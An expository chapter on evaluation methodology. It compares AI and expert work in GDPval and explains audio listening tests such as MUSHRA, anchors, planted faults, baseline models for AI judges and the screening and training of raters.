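For open-ended work, an experimenter can hide a human expert's answer among the AI answers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

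Other experts in the same occupation graded the results for 220 of the tasks. They saw the request and any accompanying files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work from best to worst. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt against the expert's work.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each verdict had only two possible outcomes, graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to full agreement. An automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time.

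The grading wasn't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so some graders may have guessed which work came from an AI. A hidden copy of a recording avoids this problem because it is identical to the original.

Since then, AI models have overtaken the expert answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these shares of wins or ties:

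| Model | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Graders preferred the expert's work to GPT-5.5's only 15% of the time. The measure counts every tie in the models' favour. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the expert would score 60%, not 50%. Even allowing for this, most of these models are well ahead of the expert.

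The expert answer is therefore no longer a ceiling, and experimenters can't treat a vote against it as a mistake or use it to check whether a grader is paying attention. They can still use it to test whether a model has reached a human standard, and as a fixed point for comparing models from different years. It is becoming less useful for comparing the best models. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points, but if each score came from one verdict on each of 220 tasks, its standard error would be about 2.4 points.

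AI judges don't solve this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy that AI systems use to do GDPval tasks, used an AI judge to compare the systems' work with the experts'. In a consistency check, three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, slightly more than the human graders did in 2025. But judges can agree because they are right or because they share blind spots, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

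Patwardhan and colleagues expected models to catch up with the experts, and suggested replacing the expert answers with the work of ever stronger models. The testing company Artificial Analysis has adapted the tasks to rank models on an Elo scale, which has no ceiling, but the leaders are again close together. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes releases from November 2026, the top six entries range from 1,866 to 1,830 points, each with a margin of error of 22 to 27 points. On the usual Elo scale, the first would beat the sixth about 55% of the time.

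A newer model doesn't always score higher, either. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the adapted test, and observed that Astra took far fewer steps per task.

### When a synthetic voice rivals the recording

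Speech synthesis shows what can happen when experimenters keep using a reference that the systems now match in quality. Researchers borrowed MUSHRA from codec testing and used a human recording of the same sentence as the reference. But a synthetic voice isn't a damaged copy of that recording, so it may stress a different word or pause in a different place and still sound just as natural.

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) tested three speech synthesizers in Hindi and Tamil. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners across all their experiments. In the standard test, listeners heard a labelled human recording, then rated on a scale from 0 to 100 a hidden copy of it, the synthetic voices and an anchor. In Tamil, the hidden recording scored 85.2 and the best synthetic voice, StyleTTS2, scored 71.4.

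The researchers then asked 15 listeners per language to compare two samples at a time without knowing which was human. On a scale from −3 to +3, the Tamil listeners preferred StyleTTS2 to the recording by 0.24, with a margin of error of 0.09, although it had trailed by 14 points in the MUSHRA test. In Hindi, the best voice, VITS, trailed by 16.5 points in the MUSHRA test but by only 0.10 in the blind comparisons.

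Varadhan and colleagues call this reference-matching bias. They attribute it to listeners rating how closely a voice matches the labelled recording, even when they should be rating how natural it sounds. One result in Hindi supports this explanation, where the anchor, a muffled version of the recording with the same rhythm and intonation, scored 70.8, higher than all three synthetic voices.

Careless listening is an unlikely explanation. In an extended test, the researchers included the VITS voice twice without telling the listeners, and the two copies averaged 68.99 and 68.47. The ratings were therefore repeatable on average, but this check would not reveal a bias that affects both copies equally.

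The researchers tried three changes to the test. The first removed the labelled recording but kept the hidden one. The second kept the labelled recording and had listeners use a score sheet to count mispronunciations, odd pauses and other faults, and to rate qualities such as liveliness. A formula turned these entries into a score. The third combined both changes. The table compares the recording with the best synthetic voice.

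| Test | Hindi: recording | Hindi: best voice | Hindi: gap | Tamil: recording | Tamil: best voice | Tamil: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 84.2 | 67.7 | 16.5 | 85.2 | 71.4 | 13.8 |
| No labelled recording | 76.4 | 68.8 | 7.6 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 |
| Score sheet | 90.9 | 75.6 | 15.3 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 5.8 |
| Both changes | 88.6 | 85.7 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 91.1 | 4.9 |

Removing the label more than halved the gap in both languages. In Hindi, most of the change came from lower scores for the recording, probably because listeners could no longer recognize it as a copy of the labelled version and reward it for matching. The recording still came first in every version of the test, so the claim that the Tamil voice is better than the human one depends on the blind comparisons by 15 people. The evidence that the two voices are close is much stronger.

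The score sheet mainly reduced noise. The spread of scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. This was an improvement because it helped to separate the systems rather than squeezing them together. In Tamil, the distance between StyleTTS2 and VITS grew from about 0.3 standard deviations to 0.9. In Hindi, the distance between VITS and the weakest voice, FastSpeech2, grew from 0.16 to 0.26. However, only 20 listeners per language used each version of the score sheet, and the result depends on how much weight the researchers gave to each fault.

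MUSHRA's usual rule for excluding raters would make the bias worse, because it removes listeners who often rate the hidden recording below 90, including any who prefer the synthetic voice.

For text, these results suggest that an expert answer should stay unlabelled, as it does in GDPval. Raters who knew which answer was the expert's would probably reward imitation and mark down a better approach. Labelling the reference makes more sense when any departure from it is an error, as when an AI transcribes a speech word for word.

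### Rating without a reference

Audio engineers also have a standard for comparing systems when there is no original sound to match, such as different methods of creating a three-dimensional effect in headphones. ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (BS.2132, 2019) keeps much of MUSHRA's layout but removes the given reference. Listeners hear the same excerpt through five to nine systems and rate each on a 100-point scale from bad to excellent. They compare each sound with an "internal reference", their own expectation of how it should sound. They can also rate specific qualities, such as how precisely they can locate a sound.

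Without a hidden reference, the experimenter has to check the listeners in other ways. ITU recommends about 20 or more experienced listeners and has each of them rate at least two samples twice. The experimenter uses the ratings to calculate each listener's reliability (how closely repeated ratings agree) and discrimination (the ability to perceive differences between items). Both matter, because a listener who gives everything a 70 is perfectly reliable but can't discriminate.

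Removing the reference seems to make ratings noisier. *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference* (Digby, 2024) contains an email discussion among hearing researchers. In it, Thomas Biberger described a study by Schepker and colleagues in which 20 people rated earphones with and without a reference. They were generally more reliable and better at telling the devices apart with a reference. Hannes Helmholz reported more variation and inconsistency in his own test without a reference than in earlier MUSHRA tests, although he hadn't compared the two methods directly.

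An experimenter therefore has to choose between more precise ratings that favour resemblance to the reference and noisier ones that allow for an answer better than the reference. For open-ended questions, the noisier ratings are usually safer, because adding raters reduces noise but not a bias they all share.

An ordinary preference vote already resembles a BS.2132 test, since voters judge both answers by their own expectations. But it usually lacks the repeated items and systems of well-understood quality, which the ITU also recommends including where possible. Without such systems, a set of scores between 60 and 70 could mean that all the systems tested are mediocre or that the listeners had high expectations.

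## Anchors of known quality

A listening-test score is easier to interpret if the same listeners have also graded an anchor, which is a recording of known quality. Suppose a codec scores 65 out of 100. If the listeners gave 60 to an anchor with half its treble missing, the codec is doing badly, but if they gave that anchor 20, it is doing fairly well. Anchors may also be easier to adapt to text than the hidden reference, because anyone can make a good answer worse.

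### The MUSHRA screen

In a MUSHRA test, each screen covers one excerpt of about ten seconds. One button, labelled as the original, plays the unprocessed excerpt. The other buttons are unlabelled, and play the excerpt through each codec, a hidden copy of the original, and two anchors. The listener rates each of these on a slider from 0 to 100, which is divided into five equal bands labelled bad (0–20), poor (20–40), fair (40–60), good (60–80) and excellent (80–100). A test of eight codecs has eleven sliders, and the ITU recommends no more than twelve.

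The listener must give at least one version 100, since the original is among them, but doesn't have to rate the worst one bad. The ITU suggests locking every slider except the one for the sound playing, because some listeners play two versions in a row and then score the wrong one.

In a BS.1116 trial, the listener compares each codec only with the original. Two codecs with obvious faults may get the same grade, even if the listener would clearly prefer one of them in a direct comparison. MUSHRA listeners can switch directly between codecs. They tend to form a rough impression of the whole set and sort the versions before choosing grades.

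The two standard anchors are copies of the original without its high frequencies. The low anchor keeps only the sound below 3.5 kHz, roughly as an old telephone line does, and the middle anchor keeps everything below 7 kHz. These limits match the lines that broadcasters used for coordinating staff and for commentary.

The ITU warns that a test may be invalid if most systems score between 80 and 100, which is relevant to some recent codecs. In *Switchcodec* (2026), 20 experienced listeners gave the new codec 91.7 and 93.4 at two bit rates, a rival called DAC 86.3 and 88.9, and an older codec, EnCodec, 61.3 and 70.4. The listeners clearly heard faults in EnCodec, but four of the six scores are above 80. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored a codec above the hidden original, as listeners who can't tell them apart often do.

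A test can also saturate below 80. In *GS-Codec* (2026), unpaid volunteers gave the hidden original an average of 78.6, with a margin of error of 5.4, and gave one version of the new codec 77.7. Since the original should get 100, many volunteers either failed to recognize it or avoided the top of the scale. The gap between a codec's score and the hidden original's is therefore a better sign of saturation than the codec's score alone.

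### What makes a good anchor

Filtering poorly imitates the errors a modern codec can make. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) point out that codecs built on generative neural networks can produce clean, natural speech with a wrong consonant, a different intonation or a slightly different voice. Experimenters still use filtered anchors with such codecs. *LILAC* (2026), for example, included both filtered versions alongside five neural codecs.

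ITU recognizes that anchors can affect the results and would like them to resemble the faults of the systems under test. It gives six requirements for a new anchor, as guidance rather than as binding rules. Compared with the filtered versions, the new anchor should:

1. leave the order of the tested systems substantially unchanged;
2. lead listeners to spread the tested systems over more of the scale;
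3. sound more like the tested systems, even if listeners then take longer to grade it;
4. allow sensitive comparisons between systems of middling quality;
5. come in a low and a middle version that score about 20 to 30 points apart;
6. do similar damage to every excerpt.

The sixth requirement is a problem for filters, which barely change a low organ note but remove most of a cymbal crash. The first requirement is debatable, because it assumes that tests with the old anchors put the systems in the right order. An anchor that helped listeners notice wrong consonants might change the order for a good reason.

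### How the other items change a score

Listeners tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, however narrow the range of quality they hear, which is called range-equalizing bias. A codec that scores 70 beside three worse ones may score 50 beside three better ones. Listeners also tend to space their scores equally when several items are nearly alike, which is called stimulus spacing bias. Two experiments on MUSHRA found systematic discrepancies of up to 22%, which these two biases could explain.

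The stretching can help when the only aim is to rank close systems, because it magnifies small differences. But it makes the size of a gap hard to interpret. A 15-point lead may be a large improvement in one test and a barely audible one in another.

In MUSHRA-1S, the listener grades one system per screen, always beside the same original and the same anchor, to keep the context of each score constant. Lechler and Balić compared this method with standard MUSHRA and with absolute category ratings (ACR), in which a listener hears one sample without the original and picks one of five words from "bad" to "excellent". ACR can handle any number of systems, but its scale is coarse, and a listener who never hears the original may not notice that a codec has changed a word.

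The researchers used 100 recordings of clean English speech and hired listeners through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. At least six people rated each recording in the two MUSHRA tests, and eight in the ACR test. In a pilot with about 30 ratings per recording, the overall average settled after about six ratings, but the researchers suggest 15 for studies that need more precision.

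The experiments used different codecs and different anchors. The low anchor was Opus, a common codec for internet calls, at 6 kilobits per second, and the high anchor was Opus at 9, which sounds noticeably better.

| Codecs tested | Anchor | Standard MUSHRA and MUSHRA-1S | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of Opus at 9 kilobits per second | Low | Same order; scores at most 3.4 points apart | Same order, with slightly smaller gaps |
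| Four unreleased codecs, A to D | High | Scores at most 0.5 points apart; both methods separated C from D | Did not separate C from D |
| Four strong codecs: ESC, Stablecodec, Bigcodec and DAC | Low | Disagreed on whether ESC or Stablecodec was better | Agreed with MUSHRA-1S |
| The same four | High | Same order; no significant differences in score | Could not separate neighbouring codecs |

ACR worked well enough when the codecs were easy to tell apart, but it saturated when all of them were good. The two MUSHRA methods could still separate some of those good codecs, so similar scores on one kind of rating don't show that listeners can't hear a difference.

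The higher anchor lowered the codecs' scores. It widened the gaps between ESC, Stablecodec and Bigcodec, but narrowed the gap between the best two, Bigcodec and DAC. Lechler and Balić suspect that both sounded poor beside the original, which had a higher sampling rate than any of the codecs and so contained more treble.

The disagreement about ESC and Stablecodec remains unexplained. With the low anchor, Stablecodec scored below ESC in MUSHRA-1S but not in standard MUSHRA. The disagreement persisted after the researchers checked for outlying listeners and setup errors, collected more ratings for the standard test, and ran MUSHRA-1S again on both codecs. With the high anchor, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC in both tests. The particular faults of the low anchor may have influenced listeners, but the ACR listeners, who had no anchor beside each sample, also rated Stablecodec lower. Whatever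 the cause, changing only the anchor reversed the order of two good codecs in MUSHRA-1S, which the first of ITU's requirements is meant to prevent.

Some of the close agreement between the two MUSHRA methods is automatic, because the researchers adjusted the MUSHRA-1S scores so that the anchor and the original had the same values as in the standard test. Only the scores of the codecs in between provide evidence of agreement. The researchers also treated standard MUSHRA as the truth, although it has biases of its own.

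The method has since moved closer to official use. In June 2026, the documents of a machine-learning codec working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, included a draft by Lechler and Wojcicki (2026), *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions*. The draft, which is not an approved standard, proposes MUSHRA-1S for clean speech and other tests for noisy speech and intelligibility. The organizers of a 2025 competition for low-resource codecs have already used these tests. *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (2025) applied MUSHRA-1S to 17 codec settings, more than would fit on one MUSHRA screen.

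Lechler and Wojcicki acknowledge that MUSHRA-1S is slightly less sensitive to very small differences, which listeners may notice only in a direct comparison. In their example scores for clean speech, a speech codec called DRED scored 60.6 at 1,772 bits per second and 62.3 at 957, with margins of error of 1.5 and 1.7. On recordings with noise and echo, which listeners rated on a different scale from 1 to 5, the higher-bitrate version scored 3.1 and the other 2.7, a difference in quality that the clean speech scores did not show.

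### Linking one test to another

ITU says that experimenters should not rescale each new test so that an additional anchor always gets the same score. It gives no reason, but one follows from its description of the method. Listeners grade each item partly by comparing it with the others on the screen, so an anchor's score can depend on which other items are in the test.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In one test, the original gets 100, an anchor 40 and codec X 70. Two years later, X appears beside much better codecs. The original still gets 100, but the anchor drops to 20 and X to 45. Stretching the new scores so that the anchor returns to 40 gives X a score of

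40 + (45 − 20) × (100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 58.75

After rescaling, X appears 11 points worse, although nobody has changed it. The calculation corrects the two ends of the scale and adjusts the scores in between as if they had moved in proportion.

MUSHRA-1S conflicts with the ITU's advice because Lechler and Balić propose this kind of adjustment for tracking codecs over long periods. They have a reasonable defence, since a MUSHRA-1S listener always hears the same original and anchor and never hears a rival codec. But they acknowledge that listeners' expectations can still change as technology improves and people get used to it. Their experiments compared methods over a short period, so the results don't show whether a score of 70 will mean the same thing in five years.

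AI developers who want scores that last for years would face the same problem. They could include answers from a 2024 model in every annual survey and rescale the ratings so that its average never changes. The repeated answers would help to reveal drift, such as the growing share of "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found on unchanged pairs of models, but correcting the drift is harder. Including two or three old models of different quality would at least help developers notice when rescaling won't work. If the gaps between their scores have changed, no single shift or stretch can make the new ratings comparable with the old ones.

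### Planting faults in text and code

An experimenter can make a text anchor by adding faults to a sound answer. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this with research papers and provides useful examples, although AI systems rather than people looked for the errors. One edit changed a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×", which contradicted the results later in the paper. Another changed the claim that a method "performs comparably" to earlier ones into a claim that it "consistently surpasses" them. A third reversed the statement that the training and test data did not overlap.

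Grading the faults by size is the difficult part, because a serious fault can be hard to see. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a set of short programs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. Other bugs broke only the conventions of a trade. One program, for example, calculated part of an annual insurance premium by dividing by 365 instead of the actual number of days in the year. AI reviewers detected these bugs at rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A human panel would probably vary in a similar way, with an actuary immediately noticing a bug that a web developer would miss.

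Omissions are another special case. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that clinicians may find it particularly hard to spot what a draft leaves out, because nothing on the page is wrong. A single scale of fault size that mixed omissions, wrong numbers and obscure conventions would be very uneven. It seems better to use one kind of fault at a time and vary its amount, for example by changing the number of false statements in an explanation or the number of inputs on which a program fails.

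The experimenter also has to reword the faulty version. If two long answers match except for one number, a rater who doesn't understand the subject can still find the fault by looking for the difference. The test would then make the panel look much better at finding faults than it is when it compares answers from two different models.

The results below are invented for a panel that will judge factual explanations. An expert writes sound answers with 20 factual statements each, then makes reworded versions in which 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the statements are false. For each number of false statements, the raters compare a sound answer with a faulty one 400 times and choose the better answer. The last column corrects for lucky guesses with the earlier formula, rearranged as D = 2p − 1.

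| False statements out of 20 | Raters choose the sound answer | Raters detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 2 | 62% | 24% |
| 4 | 71% | 42% |
| 8 | 87% | 74% |

The 75% that marks the discrimination limit is a quarter of the way from 71% to 87%, so a straight line between those two points puts the limit at roughly 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 false statements. The 71% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which alone could put the limit anywhere from 4 to 5.6.

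The same panel then compares models A and B on similar questions and prefers A in 58% of 400 votes. That is halfway between 54% and 62%, so A's lead is about as visible to these raters as 1.5 false statements in 20, or 0.3 times their discrimination limit. Given the margin of error on the 58%, the lead could be equivalent to between 0.8 and 2.2 false statements.

These units can help to compare panels. A sharper panel might prefer A in 65% of votes, but its curve would also be steeper, so 65% might again correspond to about 1.5 false statements. The difference between the two panels' vote shares would then come from the panels, not from a change in the models. The table also shows how large a fault this panel could easily miss, which matters when an experimenter interprets an even split.

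A may have won through a friendlier tone or a clearer layout, so the conversion does not mean that B makes 1.5 more mistakes per answer. Nearly everyone agrees that a false statement makes an answer worse, but raters differ on tone, and their opposite preferences can cancel out and make an obvious difference look like a tiny fault.

### How often people find planted faults

The most relevant human evidence comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors reviewed code with deliberately inserted bugs and wrote down the problems they found. They took a median of 50 minutes per task but caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. According to the paper, the contractors knew Python reasonably well but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required.

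OpenAI could have found better reviewers, but these contractors were typical of the people it used for ChatGPT, which makes the result more relevant to preference votes. People who miss a bug during a long search are unlikely to notice it when they only have to choose between two programs, although seeing a working version beside the faulty one might help.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) includes a very small test of how the type of error affects detection. One programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three objected to the ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a hidden opt-out. Only the programmer noticed a security hole that would let attackers send commands to the database. Nobody fully identified a contradiction about whether the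 system should process data immediately or in batches, although the programmer raised a related concern. Three readers are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but a test this small is a useful model for a pilot. If all three had missed every error, or found every one, the researchers would have known to change the errors.

Detection rates from an open search like this are not directly comparable with vote shares, because vote shares include lucky guesses. If a third of raters detect a fault and the rest guess, the answer without the fault will get 67% of the votes.

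An experimenter who plants faults knows exactly how many there are to find. Natural errors are a less precise test because no one has a complete list of them. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but an error that both the clinicians and the researchers missed would not appear in either figure.

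### Weaker models as anchors

Answers from a weaker model are easier to produce than planted faults, and their mistakes look more like those of the models under test. However, the size of the mistakes is unknown, and on some prompts the weaker model may give the better answer. The experimenter therefore has to use the ratings to place the weaker model on the scale.

Many automated benchmarks already use a model as an anchor. An AI judge compares every model with the same baseline model, and the benchmark ranks the models by how often they win. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. Five AI judges compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, and the paper then checked which single baseline would best reproduce the ranking from all the pairwise comparisons.

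Models from the middle of the ranking worked best as baselines. With one judge, the ranking based on the mid-level Gemma 3 27B put only 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 21 for the ranking based on o3, the strongest model in the set. Very weak baselines also did poorly. The choice of baseline affected agreement with Arena's human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge did.

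An extreme baseline gives lopsided results. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so wins and losses alone can't show which of the other models was better on those prompts. The judges could also mark a win as slight or clear, which recovered some information. Even so, two models got different verdicts against o3 only 45% of the time on average, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the highest of any baseline.

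This waste increases the number of prompts required. An experimenter needs 617 prompts on which two models' verdicts differ to have an 80% chance of showing that one model does better on 55% of them. That means about 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a trial run on ten prompts was usually enough to identify the worst baselines. They recommend comparing every pair directly when there are three models or fewer.

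Rankings can also change with the baseline because preferences aren't always transitive (a judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A). *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20. On average, 61% kept their place between any two rankings. This measure is strict, since two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved.

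One of their examples shows how the shifts arise. The judge split evenly between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The stronger of two judges also contradicted itself on single prompts, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened 8.5% of the time with three similar models and 4% with three clearly different ones. Baseline comparisons are therefore least dependable for close models.

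In *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, switching to a different baseline model shifted the win rates but left the ranking largely the same. This need not conflict with the other results, because a ranking of models that are far apart can survive changes that would reorder close ones. All three studies of baselines relied on AI judges. Human voters may contradict themselves more or less often than AI judges, but a baseline that nearly always wins or loses will waste their votes in the same way.

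A good baseline for close comparisons therefore has to improve along with the models. The human experts in GDPval have already become an extreme baseline. But replacing a baseline breaks the link with earlier results. Developers could keep two anchors in each round of ratings, a familiar one for continuity and a newer one near the level of the current models, and replace only one at a time. One set of answers would then stay the same across each change, so developers could see whether the raters' standards had changed.

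## Selecting, training and screening raters

Control trials show which raters can detect a difference and which are guessing. An experimenter can use the results to choose a panel whose votes are more informative than the general public's.

### What guessing raters cost

Suppose one rater in five can tell two models' answers apart and picks the better one 75% of the time, while the other four guess. The better model wins 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55% of the votes, a preference margin of 0.05. By the 2.63/δ² rule, showing its lead takes about 1,050 votes. A panel of only the discerning raters would have a margin of 0.25 and need about 42 votes.

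The experimenter has to find these raters first. Suppose 50 candidates each judge 20 control pairs, which have a known right answer and are about as difficult as the real comparison, and everyone who gets at least 14 right joins the panel. About eight of the ten discerning candidates will pass, and about two of the 40 guessers will pass by luck. This panel has a margin of 0.19 and needs about 70 votes. Including the 1,000 control trials, the first comparison takes about 1,070 judgements, slightly more than without screening.

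Screening reduces the total number of judgements when the experimenter reuses the panel. Ten comparisons would take about 1,700 judgements with the panel and 10,500 without it. These figures assume that people who do well on the control pairs also do well on the real ones, and that votes are independent. Assuming independence is riskier with ten people than with a thousand.

### Choosing and training listeners

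For codecs with very small faults, the ITU recommends using data only from listeners with expertise in detecting them. Experimenters can select these listeners before the test (pre-screening) using hearing tests, results from earlier listening tests or a short trial run. Strict selection makes a test more efficient but may make the result less relevant to anyone outside the panel.

The listeners then train on the material they are about to grade. In ITU's example schedule, groups of about four spend up to three hours of the first morning listening to all the excerpts. The organizers explain the systems under test, play some of the worst faults, and let the listeners practise switching and grading. Listeners may discuss the faults they hear but not how they will grade them, so they learn from each other what to listen for and decide for themselves how much it matters. According to ITU, good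 training can turn some people who start with little ability into experts for the purposes of the test.

The blind grading takes place in the afternoon, in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes separated by breaks at least as long. Twenty listeners are often enough under tightly controlled conditions. If the codecs are nearly transparent, the experimenter should recruit more listeners, because more will fail the screening after the test.

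Schinkel-Bielefeld (2016) tested a training course for people with no technical background in *Training listeners for multi-channel audio quality evaluation in MUSHRA*. Expert listeners had picked out short sections of the recordings and described the faults they heard. The trainees read these comments, received general advice on strategy, and got feedback after each rating. Their performance improved during the session and did not drop when they repeated the test without the comments or moved on to new recordings. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

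The trainees also began to listen more like experts, replaying short sections and comparing with the original more often. Raters of text and code could learn similar habits, such as running a program on an empty input or looking up the one figure an answer depends on. However, text raters shouldn't train on the exact answers they will later judge, because once someone has pointed out a wrong date, they can spot it again from memory alone. It is safer to train them on the same kinds of fault in different answers.

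### Deciding whose grades to keep

After a BS.1116 test, the experimenter checks whether each listener was guessing. The check is a one-sided t-test on the listener's difference grades:

t = m / (s/√n)

Here m is the mean difference grade (close to zero for a guesser), s is the standard deviation and n is the number of trials. The listener who misjudged the speech excerpt in the earlier example had a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58 over five trials, so t = −1.93. At the 5% level she needed a t of −2.13 or lower to pass, so the experimenter would discard all her grades. With the same mean and standard deviation over 15 trials, her t would have been −3.35, and she would have passed easily.

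Obvious faults can make this test too lenient. A listener who hears three obvious faults and guesses on everything else may still have a clearly negative mean difference grade. ITU therefore recommends leaving out items with average difference grades between −2 and −4, because most people hear their faults. The experimenter may also leave out items on which nobody hears a fault, because they make experts look as if they are guessing. ITU also proposes a stricter version that repeats the t-test after removing a listener's most extreme grades and keeps only listeners who still pass.

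Many checks on online raters only test whether they are paying attention. Broukhim and colleagues, for example, planted a nonsense answer, but participants who spotted it might still have been unable to tell two good answers apart.

The ITU's rule for MUSHRA is simpler. It excludes a listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If over a quarter of the listeners score the middle anchor that high on some item, the anchor's filter probably did little damage to that item, so it doesn't count against anyone. In a test with only six excerpts, one score below 90 for the original is enough for exclusion, because it is 17% of the items. A listener who gives every codec 95 still passes if they give the original 100 and the anchors low scores.

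BS.1116 calls it "never justifiable" to exclude listeners because their grades are far from the average. ITU gives the example of a listener who correctly identifies the coded version every time but always gives it 1.0, the worst grade. Removing her would shape the data to fit the experimenter's expectations, and one unusual expert has little influence on the result in a panel of adequate size. If the experimenter distrusts the data, ITU's only remedy is to correct the procedure and repeat the whole test with new listeners.

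If a fault is so small that only one listener in ten hears it, the average grade will indicate hardly any fault, and the listener furthest from the average may be the only one who heard it. A developer who drops raters for often disagreeing with the majority could likewise lose the most perceptive ones. Control trials avoid this problem because they compare raters with a known outcome rather than with one another.

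### Discrimination and reliability

Experimenters can also screen raters by having them score the same items twice, as in a BS.2132 test. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes eGauge, a method that uses the repeated scores to calculate each rater's discrimination and reliability. eGauge also calculates agreement, or how close the rater's scores are to the panel's.

Here are invented scores by one rater who judged four answers on a 100-point scale, then judged them again a week later.

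| Answer | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| B | 63 | 57 | 60 |
| C | 68 | 72 | 70 |
| D | 83 | 77 | 80 |

Discrimination is the variation between answers divided by the variation between repeated scores, known in statistics as an F-value. The overall average is 65, so the variation between answers is

2 × (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / (4 − 1) = 333

The factor of 2 is there because the rater scored each answer twice. Within each answer, the scores lie 2 or 3 points from their average, so the variation between repeated scores is

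(4 × 2² + 4 × 3²) / (8 − 4) = 13

Her discrimination is 333/13, or about 26. A second rater with equally steady scores but averages of 64, 65, 65 and 66 would have a discrimination of only 0.1. Both raters would have the same reliability, because eGauge calculates it by dividing the panel's average spread of scores by the rater's own variation between repeated scores, which is 13 for both.

eGauge uses a permutation test to determine what counts as a good value. It shuffles each rater's scores among the systems 150 times, separately within each round of scoring, and recalculates the measures. Shuffling removes any connection between the scores and quality, so the results show what values chance can produce. In the example, the second set of scores can be matched to the first in only 24 ways. The real match gives 26 and the next best gives 9.7, so a random match would do as well as this rater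 one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. A real test would use more answers to make lucky matches rarer.

The ITU excludes raters who fall below the threshold on discrimination or reliability and recommends further training for them. The results also include the agreement measure, but raters are not excluded for low agreement, which fits the advice in BS.1116. eGauge also leaves the anchors and the reference out of its calculations, so a rater can't pass just by noticing that a muffled recording is worse than a clear one.

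### Whether training changes taste

A trained panel is a more efficient substitute for ordinary users only if it prefers the same things. Sean Olive tested this with loudspeakers in *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003). Over 18 months, 12 trained and 256 untrained listeners rated four loudspeakers. A machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position, and neither listeners nor experimenters knew which one was playing (Olive, *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*, 2008). The trained listeners gave lower ratings overall, but both groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order.

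Trained and untrained listeners differed much more in precision. Olive (2008), in *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, compares the two groups' average F-values, which rise with both discrimination and reliability.

| Group | F-value as a share of the trained listeners' |
|---|---|
| Audio retailers | 35% |
| Professional audio reviewers | 20% |
| Audio marketing and sales staff | 10% |
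| College students | 4% |

The students gave all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings, so someone who tested only students might have concluded that the loudspeakers were almost equally good. The reviewers judged audio equipment for a living but did worse than people who sold it, which suggests that raters should not be selected by profession. Olive also mentions research in which one trained listener was as useful as eight or more untrained ones.

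Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel (2013), in *Audio quality evaluation by experienced and inexperienced listeners*, gave the same MUSHRA test to 13 experienced and 11 inexperienced listeners. The inexperienced listeners scored the codecs higher, but the two groups rarely ranked them differently. The experienced listeners spent longer on the high-quality codecs and replayed short sections more than twice as often.

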